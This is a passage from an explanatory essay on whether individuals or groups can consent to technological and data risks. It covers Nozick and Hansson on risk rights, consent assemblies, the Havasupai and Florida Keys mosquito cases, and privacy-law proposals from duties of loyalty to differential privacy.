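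Companies can also measure harm to users more easily than harm to non-users, because users' conversations are on the companies' own servers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made anything worse for them, but no company has an equivalent figure for the non-users its products affect.

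Overreliance on AI can also harm people other than its users. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after their doctors began using AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. If the doctors had lost some of their skill, a warning to them about overreliance would have been worth giving, but any harm from missed growths would have fallen on their patients.

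## Can a group or a whole public give consent?

When a technology affects too many people to ask individually, they might still be able to decide together. Collective consent is a decision by a group or its representatives that binds or protects all its members. Workers let a union negotiate for them, and voters let a parliament set speed limits. But some members of any large group will disagree with its decision, and it is doubtful whether they have consented.

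### When one refusal blocks everything

Suppose a firm wants to test driverless delivery vans in a town of 10,000 people. If every resident has to agree, one refusal stops the test. If only the firm's customers have to agree, pedestrians who never order anything bear some of the risk without having a say. A majority vote would let 5,001 residents overrule the other 4,999.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to requiring unanimous consent for technological risks, much as Steel does for medical trials. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) points out that it would let each of us veto a neighbour's coal fire, "creating a society of stalemates". He has also argued that informed consent does not transfer from the clinic, where a doctor deals with patients one at a time, to projects that affect whole groups. Nobody can say exactly who is affected, and those people can't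 all have a veto. His most important objection is that informed consent invites people to accept or refuse a finished proposal. Residents may care more about earlier choices, such as which streets the vans will use or whether the town needs them at all.

Asveld (2006) argues in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that patients seldom question the purpose of medicine, because they want to get well, but people often doubt that they need a new technology. Some opponents of 3G phone masts called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A form that listed only the masts' health risks would not have addressed this complaint. Asveld therefore recommends a fuller procedure than the one used in medicine. People could also discuss the technology's purpose, but each person would have less power to decide the outcome.

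### How small a risk violates a right?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick believed that individual rights are so strong that they leave the state little to do, which made it hard for him to explain why people may put others at risk. If a man has a right not to be killed, it seems odd that strangers may risk his life, yet every driver does so slightly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered a threshold of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) above which a risk would violate someone's rights, but he found no principled place to set it. The rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no minimum for certain harms and no obvious way to justify one for uncertain harms.

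Nozick wrote that society could ban a risky act, allow it if whoever does it compensates the people harmed, or allow it if they compensate everyone exposed to the risk. Suppose the vans give each of the 10,000 residents a one-in-100,000 chance of an injury that would cost $50,000 to put right. Paying everyone for the risk would cost 50 cents each, or $5,000. Paying only the injured would cost nothing about nine times in ten, and usually $50,000 the tenth time. The average cost is the same, but paying everyone means finding and paying 10,000 people when probably none of them will be injured. Nozick thought paying everyone was fairer but would be enormously cumbersome. He also saw that money can't compensate someone who has died, which is a reason to pay people for the risk of death while they are alive.

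Very small harms raise a different problem. If a polluter costs every American 20 cents, nobody will bother to sue, even though the total at today's population would be nearly $70 million. Nozick suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public. This might also work for the many data harms that are tiny for each person but large in total.

He also discussed a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would willingly join a pool of "normal" risks, in which each person may put the others at slight risk if they may do the same in return. This suits drivers, but a child who dies in a road accident never gets to drive. The dentist whose number a patient uploads is in a similar position if he doesn't use such apps himself.

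Nozick thought people might also owe compensation for banning a risk. Under his Principle of Compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding an act that only might cause harm must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. A society that forbids an epileptic man to drive should help him pay for taxis. It owes nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on other people, or to a manufacturer who has other profitable ways to work. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, notes that Nozick relies heavily on the idea of disadvantage while admitting that he has no theory of it.

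Later philosophers have tried to keep a right against risk without bringing ordinary life to a halt. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, pairs a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason with a right to impose some risks, because a general ban would take away too much freedom. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, similarly holds that only some risks require the exposed person's consent. Both views need a way to tell the two kinds of risk apart. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that without an adequate account of the threshold between them, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to the right. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, proposes looking for the answer in the nature of risk instead, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal the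 circumstances would have to be for it to happen.

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when something overrides it. He rejects the usual answer, that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it lets one person's gain justify another's danger. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would stop almost all traffic, since a stranger's car journey does not benefit the people it endangers. He therefore considers how people exchange risks and benefits across society. For example, a woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while people near a distant factory bear the risks of something she does buy. Hansson adds a condition of fairness, because a society could give all the dangerous jobs to one class and still leave people in that class slightly better off than they would be alone. His final rule is that nobody should face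 a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Under this rule, the dentist might have no complaint if the exchange is fair and he gains enough from other services that use other people's data. His patient's convenience alone would not justify dismissing his complaint. It seems right to consider how the exchange affects him in particular, but he and the app's owners will probably disagree about what is fair, and someone has to decide.

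### Sharing only with careful friends

Friends could decide together without any central authority if each person's consent depended on what the others do. Lovato and colleagues turned this idea into a set of privacy levels for a social network. At level 0, a user shares her posts with all her friends and lets outside apps into her account. At level 1, she shares with all her friends but keeps the apps out. At level 2, she shares only with friends who are at level 1 or 2.

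Suppose Maya is at level 2 and shares her posts with Tom, who is at level 1. Tom shares his with Lee, who is at level 0 and has given a spying app access to his account. The app reads Tom's posts through Lee's account and may infer things about Maya from what it learns about Tom. Maya's setting protects her if the app reads only what Lee's friends share with him, but not always if it also infers things about those friends' friends.

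Lovato and colleagues simulated this more powerful kind of spying on 95 Facebook friendship networks from American colleges, as they stood in 2005. They assumed that two-thirds of users would never leave level 0 and that the spy controlled 1% of those users' accounts, which was enough to observe at least 90% of all users under the default settings. Level 2 had little effect until about one user in five chose it. When a third of all users did, nearly half of the accounts escaped observation, including some at lower levels, although the stricter settings blocked only about 22% of the data flow.

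Most of this protection disappeared when people had accounts on two networks and chose their settings separately, because the spy could get around a strict setting on one by using the other. A large protected group began to form only when about 90% of level 2 users applied the strict setting on both networks.

The simulation shows that conditional consent could work, but its assumptions are optimistic. The best result requires everyone who cares at all about privacy to choose the strictest setting, but only 7% of the chatbot users in Malki and colleagues' survey had opted out of training. The model also assigned settings at random and treated all accounts at level 0 as equally easy to capture, while real spies may prefer people with many friends. Level 2 governs only what a user shares herself, so it doesn't stop Tom from writing about Maya, or a patient from uploading the dentist's number.

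### Consent assemblies

A panel of randomly chosen citizens could decide whether to consent on behalf of people who have never met. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) calls such a panel a consent assembly and models it on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used to discuss abortion and other questions.

A regulator or company would first submit a written request explaining how it wants to use people's data, why, and what the likely effects are. In existing assemblies, organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and income. A consent assembly might also need a mix of attitudes to privacy. Members would question the company, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, then debate in small groups with a neutral facilitator. They could accept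 the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. To keep the number of assemblies manageable, each would consider a purpose, such as improving websites, instead of a single company. Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward, and new members would reconsider them when the technology or the law changed.

In one of Kyi and colleagues' invented examples, a start-up wants to buy photos from several online platforms to train an image generator. Because the photos may show people who have never used the platforms, the assembly includes such people, and it refuses the request. An invented example can't show what a real panel would do, but the design does give non-users a vote, which no privacy notice does.

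Real assemblies usually reach broad agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% support. That may reflect good discussion, or organisers may tend to propose policies that few people oppose.

With a 75% threshold, the outcome can depend on the default. If 70% of the public would approve a data use after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 would still fall short of 75 votes about five times in six. Twenty-six members can block a use that the other 74 want if companies need the panel's approval, or block a ban that the other 74 want if companies may proceed unless the panel objects.

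Kyi and colleagues accept that a group decision may not satisfy the GDPR, which expects consent to be individual and specific. They suggest that assemblies could set defaults for people to accept or change, or help write industry codes of conduct. They also want anyone to be able to opt out. Opting out is feasible on a website where the company can recognise the person's account, but a man in the background of someone else's photo can't opt out unless somebody first identifies him.

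### Trusts and unions

Data trusts and data unions decide only for people who join them. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people hand their legal rights over their data to a trustee, who must act in the members' interests when dealing with companies. People could choose between trusts with different aims, such as one that shares data generously with medical researchers and one that shares almost nothing. A data union would bargain with companies much as a trade union does, and could threaten to withhold its members' data to get better terms.

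This kind of organisation could help Ana and Ben, who are better off if both refuse to sell but can't count on each other. A strike of millions would be harder to organise. A factory needs most of its workers every day, but a company like Target can learn a pattern from the few people who disclose something, so it could ignore a strike by nearly everyone else. A strike is more promising where the company needs each person's data, or constantly needs fresh data, as a traffic map does.

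Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, tried to extend the idea of a trust to people who had not joined anything. It planned a district on Toronto's waterfront where sensors would collect data about anyone walking past, and in 2018 it proposed an independent trust to control how organisations used that data. Critics objected that a company was designing the body that would oversee it. Sidewalk Labs gave up the trust in 2019 and the project in 2020, so nobody found out whether the trust would have protected passers-by.

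### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, already had a government that could speak for them when researchers from Arizona State University began collecting members' blood in 1990. Many members had diabetes and gave blood hoping the research would explain why. The consent form referred more broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders", and scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of these other uses in 2003 at a student's doctoral presentation. The tribe and some of its members sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the remaining samples.

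The members' consent was at least defective, because they didn't know about the other studies. But a perfect consent form would not have resolved everything. The migration research implied that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, which contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon. A member who gladly agreed to that research would have helped to challenge a belief that belonged to the whole tribe.

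Under Indigenous data governance, the nation decides as well as each individual. The Navajo Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. Since 2018, the US rules for federally funded research have stated that they do not override tribal laws that give participants more protection. In 2019, an international alliance of Indigenous researchers published the CARE principles, which call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A nation's approval doesn't oblige any member to give blood, just as a mayor who permits a cluster trial can't consent for the residents.

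Under this arrangement, a member who wants to join a study may be unable to, and scientists may learn less about diseases that affect her people. She can still send her saliva to a commercial testing company, which doesn't need the nation's permission. But the nation has a membership, laws and leaders whom members can usually replace. Facebook's users, or the people in a training dataset, have no comparable body. Kyi and colleagues suggest that families or communities could decide together about DNA, though third cousins who have never met would find that difficult.

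### The mosquito vote in the Florida Keys

In November 2016 voters in the Florida Keys gave their opinion on the release of genetically modified mosquitoes, a technology that would affect everyone in the area. The British company Oxitec had offered to test the mosquitoes there after an outbreak of dengue fever in Key West in 2009 (WUSF, 2016). The modified insects mate with wild females and pass on a gene that kills both them and their offspring. The outbreak of the Zika virus in South Florida in 2016 increased the pressure to act, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the way for a trial that summer. The local mosquito control board held the vote after residents objected.

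According to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*, 58% of voters in Monroe County, which includes the Keys, supported a trial, but 65% of voters in Key Haven, the neighbourhood Oxitec had chosen for it, opposed it. Neither vote was binding. Scientific American reports that most of the five board members had promised to follow the public's decision, but the two votes conflicted.

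Both groups had a reasonable claim to decide, since Key Haven's residents would live with the experiment and the whole county stood to gain if it reduced disease. Refusing also affected other people, who would remain at risk of dengue and Zika if the wild mosquitoes stayed. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information, but Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* quotes him proposing to find other release sites "based on where people voted yes". This gave Key Haven something close to a veto, which is more than most bystanders to a new technology get.

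The Key Haven referendum fell short of consent. Of about 1,500 residents, 418 voted against the trial of Oxitec's mosquitoes and 221 voted for it, so most residents either couldn't vote or didn't. The same would be true in a neighbourhood that voted yes, and residents there who voted no could not opt out of the mosquitoes. Oxitec eventually released the mosquitoes in 2021 at sites on three other islands, without a new referendum.

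The ballot also illustrates Hansson's complaint about finished proposals. Voters were asked only whether they favoured a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, according to CBS Miami's *GMO Mosquito Release Favored In The Florida Keys*. A campaigner quoted in the Center for Food Safety's *Key Haven voters reject FDA plan to release genetically engineered mosquitoes* wanted officials to compare the method with others, such as infecting mosquitoes with a natural bacterium, but voters could not choose that option.

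### "Strong public buy-in" for superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which many leading AI researchers signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify which public would have to agree, by what majority or to which plan.

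US polls suggest that such support does not yet exist. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls are good evidence against any claim that the American public has already agreed to superintelligence, but they don't amount to a refusal, and a favourable poll wouldn't amount to consent. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a ban, a slower pace or only stricter safety rules. Respondents usually answer within seconds and without hearing from experts, whereas members of a citizens' assembly may spend days on a question. Pollsters also measure opinions rather than ask permission, so nobody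 has to act on the answers. Respondents haven't authorised a developer to do anything to them, let alone to people who weren't polled.

American polls also leave out nearly everyone superintelligence would affect. Key Haven and Monroe County disagreed about the same trial, and countries could disagree about AI in the same way. A worldwide vote would settle the disagreement only by letting a majority decide for everyone else, and no institution exists to hold one.

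### Consent or lawmaking?

A random panel can represent the public well in most respects and still leave out the people with the most to lose. If one person in 1,000 is hiding from a violent former partner, a panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including no such person. Kyi and colleagues propose separate assemblies for vulnerable groups, but the organisers would first have to know which groups to look for. Kyi and colleagues also worry that companies would try to influence the members, so they want a neutral body to run the process.

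The harder objection concerns people who lose the vote. If they may opt out, the group has only set a default, and each person still gives or withholds her own consent. If they may not, the group has made a rule that works like a law. A driver who voted against a lower speed limit has to obey it, but it would be strange to say she consented to it. Kyi and colleagues compare collective consent to democracy and trade unions, and the comparison with democracy suggests that a binding assembly would be a small legislature. This supports the democratic control of data that the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen favours, but it is also a reason to call that control lawmaking rather than consent.

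Calling a collective decision "consent" matters because a person who was outvoted still has a complaint about the risk, unlike someone who agreed to it. Officials who say that "the community consented" may feel free to ignore her, whereas a legislature that knows it has imposed a risk has reason to limit it, share the benefits fairly and compensate anyone it harms.

Citizens' assemblies could still improve ordinary lawmaking. Their members have time to study one subject and don't have to finance an election campaign. But voters can't remove them for a bad decision, so it seems better for them to advise an elected parliament, as Ireland's assemblies do.

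Voters who lose in a democracy can try to reverse the decision later. This works for a speed limit, and it should work for Oxitec's mosquitoes, which would probably die out if the releases stopped. It would not work for a technology that nobody could withdraw, and some who signed the statement fear that superintelligence would be one.

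## What do privacy scholars propose instead of consent?

If a group decision that binds its dissenters is really a law, someone has to work out what that law should say. Privacy scholars have been making suggestions for about twenty years, and doubts about consent have since spread well beyond their field. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) traces these doubts across US law, which has come to rely more on people's agreement while lawyers have grown less sure that the agreement is real or justifies much.

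Few of the proposals would abolish consent. Some give it less weight, and others impose duties, limits or charges on firms regardless of what customers agree to. Many of the scholars were thinking mainly of the customer, so it is worth asking whether each idea would also protect the dentist whose number a patient uploaded.

### Consent that counts for less

Solove would keep consent but take away most of its power. The law usually treats consent as all or nothing, and a firm that has it may do a great deal. His "murky consent" would be a weak licence that a regulator or court could cancel, and a firm relying on it would owe four duties. It would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, so an opt-out might do for a trivial use, while a dangerous one would need a pop-up warning and a step that slows people down. It could not use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect. It would have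 to put their interests before its own. Finally, it would have to avoid creating an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals or society, or the consent would be invalid.

Under many current laws, a firm can train AI on its customers' data by adding a sentence to its privacy notice. Under Solove's rule, that sentence would have no effect unless people already expected the use.

Of Solove's duties, the duty to avoid unreasonable risk is the one that could help third parties, and he says explicitly that the law should be concerned when one person's choices affect others. A regulator could use it against the app that works out who belongs to a support group. But cancelling consent stops a firm only if the firm needed consent. In much of the US, a company may handle the dentist's number without anyone's permission unless a specific law forbids it, so Solove's duties would have to be part of a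 law that, like the GDPR, requires firms to have a legal basis for handling personal data.

Firms will object that they can't tell in advance which uses of data a court will find unreasonable. Solove regards this as an advantage, because a firm that is never sure of its licence will be careful. That may be true of a large company with a legal department, but a small one may give up harmless uses out of fear, or never hear of the duties at all. Solove also accepts that the scheme fails if regulators defer to firms about what is reasonable.

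Replying to Solove in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), Elvy argues that he gives up on contract law too early. Some US courts now look closely at what an online customer saw. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), an appeals court refused to presume that a person who clicks a box has noticed everything on the page, let alone text behind a link. Courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that customers supposedly accept just by using a site. Elvy would apply similar tests to privacy consent at every level of risk. She also points out that Solove never says what separates high risk from low.

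These tests would probably catch a notice that reads "enable other features", but not a clear notice that people accept without thinking. Contract law also barely covers a dentist who is not a party to the contract.

Other scholars want to repair consent. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would require firms to produce evidence that a customer understood what she agreed to, using the kind of checks that companies already build into online ethics training. They report that their first experiments suggest this is feasible. If it works at scale, it would be the most direct remedy proposed for defective consent. But Ana and Ben would easily pass the test and would still sell.

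### Consent that is hard to get

Guggenberger (2025) argues in *Consent as Friction* that consent is valuable because it is burdensome to obtain. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it collects someone's face geometry. A doorbell camera that recognises faces would need a release from every stranger who walks past, which is impractical, and Google turned off facial recognition in its Nest cameras in the state. Google also made an app feature that matched people's selfies with paintings unavailable in Illinois and Texas, although neither state had banned facial recognition.

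Guggenberger mainly targets personalised advertising. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not rely on its terms of service to justify using people's data for such advertising. A platform that relies on consent instead must offer an equivalent service to people who refuse, if necessary for an appropriate fee, and must ask again before using the data for something new. He thinks US regulators could create similar obstacles by treating take-it-or-leave-it surveillance as an unfair trade practice. Advertisers might then go back to matching adverts to the page, so that running shoes appear beside an article about a marathon, whoever is reading it.

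The doorbell example is unusual because the lack of consent protects the stranger: nobody can ask for her consent, so nobody may scan her face. But this protection depends on a law that requires consent from the person the data describes. If the messaging app needs only its user's agreement, the only friction is one tap by the user, and the dentist is no better off.

One objection to friction is that Europeans have already lived with it for years in the form of cookie banners. Corren argues that consent moves the work of gathering information and making decisions from firms to individuals, then leaves individuals responsible for the results. Friction also doesn't depend on how harmful a use of data is. It would obstruct a hospital that needs a million old records as much as an advertiser, and a giant platform that people open every day would get their consent more easily than a newcomer.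 Guggenberger presents the idea as realpolitik, because he would prefer democratic rules on which uses of data are legitimate but doubts that the US will adopt them soon.

### Loyalty to customers

A duty of loyalty would oblige firms not to use people's data against those people's interests. Richards and Hartzog (2021), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, distinguish two kinds of loyalty in American law. A lawyer must generally follow her client's wishes, even foolish ones, while a trustee can override a beneficiary's wishes to protect their interests, for example by refusing to buy a teenage orphan sports cars and spending the trust's money on the child's education instead. They prefer the trustee's kind for internet companies, because customers know much less than the firm and can't easily tell it what to do.

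Under a duty of loyalty, a firm could not design products or process data in ways that conflict with its customers' best interests, to the extent that those customers have exposed themselves to the firm. The duty would be heaviest for the most powerful companies, such as the largest platforms and data brokers, and customers could not sign it away. A firm might be loyal if it chose adverts for their relevance to customers, but not if it showed customers whatever advertisers could most easily sell them.

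A duty of loyalty doesn't seem to protect the dentist whose number is in a patient's contacts. The duty arises when a firm invites someone's trust and controls her data and what she sees, and she makes herself vulnerable in return. The patient has that relationship with the app, but the dentist does not. Loyalty to one person can also harm others, as it often does when lawyers serve their clients. The patient may well be better off if the app finds her friends, so an app that was perfectly loyal to her would still upload the dentist's number.

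Whether a bill would cover the dentist could depend on its wording. The Data Care Act, which US senators proposed in 2019, would have stopped a provider from benefiting at the expense of "an end user", and the dentist isn't one. A New York bill of the same year would have placed the duty on any business that collected consumers' personal information, which might have covered him. Neither bill became law.

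Richards and Hartzog recognize that a duty based on relationships doesn't cover firms that have no relationship with the people they profile. They would therefore combine the duty of loyalty with ordinary data protection rules, which apply to whoever holds the data. They also suggest a "chain link" of contracts, in which each firm that passes data on must bind the recipient to the same restrictions. US health privacy law already binds hospitals' contractors in a similar way. The chain protects a customer after her data leaves the firm, but it doesn't limit what her data reveals about other people.

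A duty of loyalty protects people better when everyone affected is a customer. A platform loyal to both Ana and Ben would not make the offer that leaves each of them 0.81 worse off. The duty is harder to apply to two cousins on a DNA site when one wants to find her relatives and the other wants to stay hidden. Richards and Hartzog quote the legal scholar Andrew Gold, who suggests that in such conflicts loyalty may have to mean fairness or impartiality. That is sensible, but it means the firm decides which cousin gets her way.

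Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Richards and Hartzog answer that partners in a law firm also have duties to one another, which sometimes give way to their duties to clients, and that companies obey plenty of laws that cost shareholders money. This reply seems right. It is harder to dismiss Khan and Pozen's other worry, that the dominant firms would give up a few of their worst practices, call themselves trustworthy and carry on with the rest.

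### Limits that no click can lift

Solove compares data to food and cars. Shoppers may choose unhealthy food, but the law doesn't let them consent to tainted food, and all cars have to meet safety standards before anyone chooses between them. Several proposals treat data the same way.

Data minimisation lets a firm collect and use only the data needed for a stated purpose, whatever people agree to. The GDPR includes this principle, and in October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case against Meta that it applies even when a firm has a legal basis such as consent. According to Guggenberger, the court held that a platform can't pool all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limiting how long it keeps the data or distinguishing between types.

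Minimisation covers people who never clicked anything because it applies to the data itself. If the messaging app's purpose is to show its user which of her friends already use it, it can compare the numbers, report the matches and delete the rest, including the dentist's. But if the firm defines the purpose as telling her whenever a friend joins, it needs to keep the dentist's number in some form indefinitely. The protection therefore depends heavily on who writes the purpose and how broadly. "Improving our AI models" has almost no limit, since a developer can nearly always argue that more data would help. A legislature can deal with this by allowing only the data needed for the service the customer asked for.

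Minimisation also does little to prevent inferences from small amounts of data. A shop that keeps only 20,000 customers' pregnancy records, all needed for its baby registry, has enough data to learn patterns that predict pregnancy. The rule's limits on use would stop the shop from guessing which other customers are pregnant, because the registry doesn't require it.

Banning particular uses avoids arguing about purposes. Illinois forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric identifiers, even with their consent. A bill introduced in Washington State in 2020, which Richards and Hartzog quote, would have barred the use of AI profiling for decisions with significant effects on consumers, such as refusing them a loan, housing or a job. The lender that screened 100,000 strangers for signs of depression would have broken that rule, even if the 5,000 volunteers had given their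 data willingly. A ban therefore protects third parties just as well as customers when the harm comes from a decision.

Banning particular uses is difficult because lawmakers have to know which ones to ban. A broad prohibition on profiling would also stop a lender from using similar methods to find reliable borrowers whom ordinary credit checks miss, while a narrow one encourages firms to develop practices that fall just outside it. Applicants also can't report a violation if they never learn that a model screened them.

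Nissenbaum, who with Barocas described the "tyranny of the minority", offers a test for deciding which uses to forbid. Her theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and in *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow means naming the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient tells her doctor about an illness in confidence, and the doctor may tell a specialist to treat her. If the same fact goes to her employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, so the flow is suspect even if the data is accurate and secure.

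Under this theory, consent is one of many possible terms for sharing information. The theory also covers the dentist, because it distinguishes the person who sends information from the person it describes. When his patient gives his number to a company that matches it against other people's contacts, both the recipient and the terms change. When she gives it to a friend with toothache, ordinary social norms probably allow it. This fits most people's intuitions better than a rule that she must always ask him, or that she never has to.

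Norms are less helpful when they are new, disputed or bad. People had no settled expectations about chatbots in 2022, and in some places it was long normal for a doctor to tell a husband about his wife's illness before telling her. Nissenbaum therefore treats a change in information flows as only a provisional violation, then asks whether the new practice serves people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A judge or an ethics committee could reasonably use this test, but it is hard to write into a statute because two honest people could apply it and disagree.

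### Borrowing from environmental law

In *Data Pollution* (2019), Omri Ben-Shahar argues that the privacy debate focuses too much on the people whose data is misused. Lawmakers treat misuse as an injury to those people, so they offer them better notices and more choices. Ben-Shahar thinks the larger problem is how one person's information affects others and damages things that everybody shares. For example, soldiers who recorded their runs with the fitness app Strava had chosen to share their routes. The company's map of its users' activity then showed the outlines of military bases in conflict zones, which put everyone on those bases in danger.

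Ben-Shahar thinks contracts, lawsuits and disclosure fail to prevent data's harms to third parties and the public for much the same reasons that they failed against factory smoke. He would adapt the tools that replaced them for pollution. Regulators could restrict how much data firms produce, as they restrict emissions, tax data production as they tax carbon, or make firms pay for data leaks. These tools could protect third parties and the public because none of them requires finding the victims and getting their consent.

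Pollution is an imperfect comparison for data. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so one tax rate can apply to all of it. A megabyte of data might be a weather reading, a map of a secret base or a scan that helps to cure a patient. A limit on quantity would treat these all alike, and a limit on harm would again require predicting the harm, which is difficult. Still, environmental law has had to deal with this problem too, because it regulates thousands of chemicals that differ greatly in toxicity.

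In *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), Dennis Hirsch compared privacy harms to pollution. One of his examples was spam, which is nearly free to send but takes a little of each recipient's time. He considered charging senders a fee like those some governments charge for emissions. A fee suits spam because each message does roughly the same small amount of harm, and it would protect people who had never dealt with the sender.

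Michael Froomkin's *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015) proposes a rule modelled on environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before a major project. Froomkin would similarly require organisations to publish a Privacy Impact Notice before they begin mass surveillance in or through public places. The rule is meant to protect passers-by. Sensors in a city street record people who never agreed to it, and the notice would let those people, or at least their newspapers and councillors, learn of the plan in time to oppose it.

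An impact assessment is a written study of a system's likely harms, required before the system is used, and it can consider anyone the system affects. But writing down a harm doesn't prevent it. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the environmental law Froomkin used as a model forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The organisation that wants to use the system also usually writes the study. The GDPR requires firms to assess high-risk uses of data but doesn't generally make them publish the result. X wrote three yearly risk reports that didn't mention Grok. Assessments would do more if an independent body could reject them, as an ethics committee can reject a medical trial.

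### Taxing data and filtering it

Economists usually respond to an externality with a tax equal to the damage. Acemoglu and colleagues consider taxing data sales, but to set the tax, the tax office would need to know how much people value their privacy. If Ana and Ben both value theirs at 2, the platform makes a profit of 0.37 by buying their data, so a tax of 0.19 on each sale would stop it. If Ben's value is 0.5 and Ana's is 10, the platform gains 0.655 by buying Ben's data alone, so the tax would have to be higher than 0.655.

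A flat tax of 0.66 would stop both harmful trades. But it would also stop two people who each value their privacy at 0.5 from selling, although their sales would leave the three parties better off by 0.63 in total. An accurate tax has to vary with whom a person's data describes and how much those people mind. To set it, the government would need much of the information that those people want to keep private.

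The economist Paul Romer has proposed a much simpler measure, a tax on digital advertising revenue with higher rates for larger companies. A tax office could collect it from companies' accounts. The tax would discourage digital advertising in general, but a firm that matched its adverts to the page would pay the same as one that profiled its readers.

Acemoglu and colleagues favour a technical solution in which everyone's data would go to a trusted mediator. Before passing each person's record to the platform, the mediator would remove the part that is correlated with other people's data. If the correlation between Ana's and Ben's data is 0.9, the mediator would subtract 0.9 times Ana's figure from Ben's, and the result would reveal nothing about her. If both choose to sell, the platform can combine the two adjusted records and recover everything it would have learned without the mediator.

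This corrects the prices. Ana now loses nothing when Ben sells, so she has no reason to accept a low offer. If both have a privacy value of 2, each would want about 1.25, and the platform would have to pay 2.51 in total for information worth half that, so it buys nothing. Two people with privacy values of 0.5 would still sell. Both outcomes are right.

The scheme has two drawbacks. The mediator needs Ana's figure to subtract it from Ben's, so a woman hiding from a violent husband has to hand over her data to keep it from being guessed. Protecting Ana can also remove most of the information in Ben's record. On a scale where 1 is complete knowledge, his original record on its own reveals 0.5 about him, but his adjusted record reveals only 0.018, because Ben and Ana are so similar that they have little information that isn't shared. The scheme works best for people who resemble each other weakly,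 and it would fail for identical twins who disagree about publishing their DNA.

### Hiding individuals in statistics

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists defined in 2006, adds random noise to an analysis so that its result barely depends on any one person. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. An analysis is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

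P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.01, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 1%.

An old survey technique shows how noise can hide individuals' answers and preserve totals. A researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" three times in four, and someone who hasn't says it one time in four, so a "yes" doesn't prove that a person has taken drugs. The first probability is three times the second, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If 400 people say "yes", the researcher can estimate that about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other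 150 came from the half of the group who told the truth, so about 300 of the 1,000 people have taken drugs.

Differential privacy limits only the effect of taking part, as Dwork has made clear. In a textbook example she and Aaron Roth use, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premium. This doesn't violate differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. For the same reason, a company could train its depression model on 5,000 volunteers with strong differential privacy, and the lender could still use it to screen 100,000 strangers. The technique is designed to preserve general patterns, and those patterns expose people who gave no data.

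Differential privacy can also fail to protect a third party who appears in the data. The dentist has no record in the app's database, but his number is in the address books of perhaps 300 patients. At ε = 0.01, the guarantee for each patient is a factor of 1.01. For 300 records together it is e³, or about 20, which is a weak guarantee. Engineers could treat every mention of him as part of one record and protect that, but they would have to add far more noise, making the results less useful.

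### Deciding together what data is for

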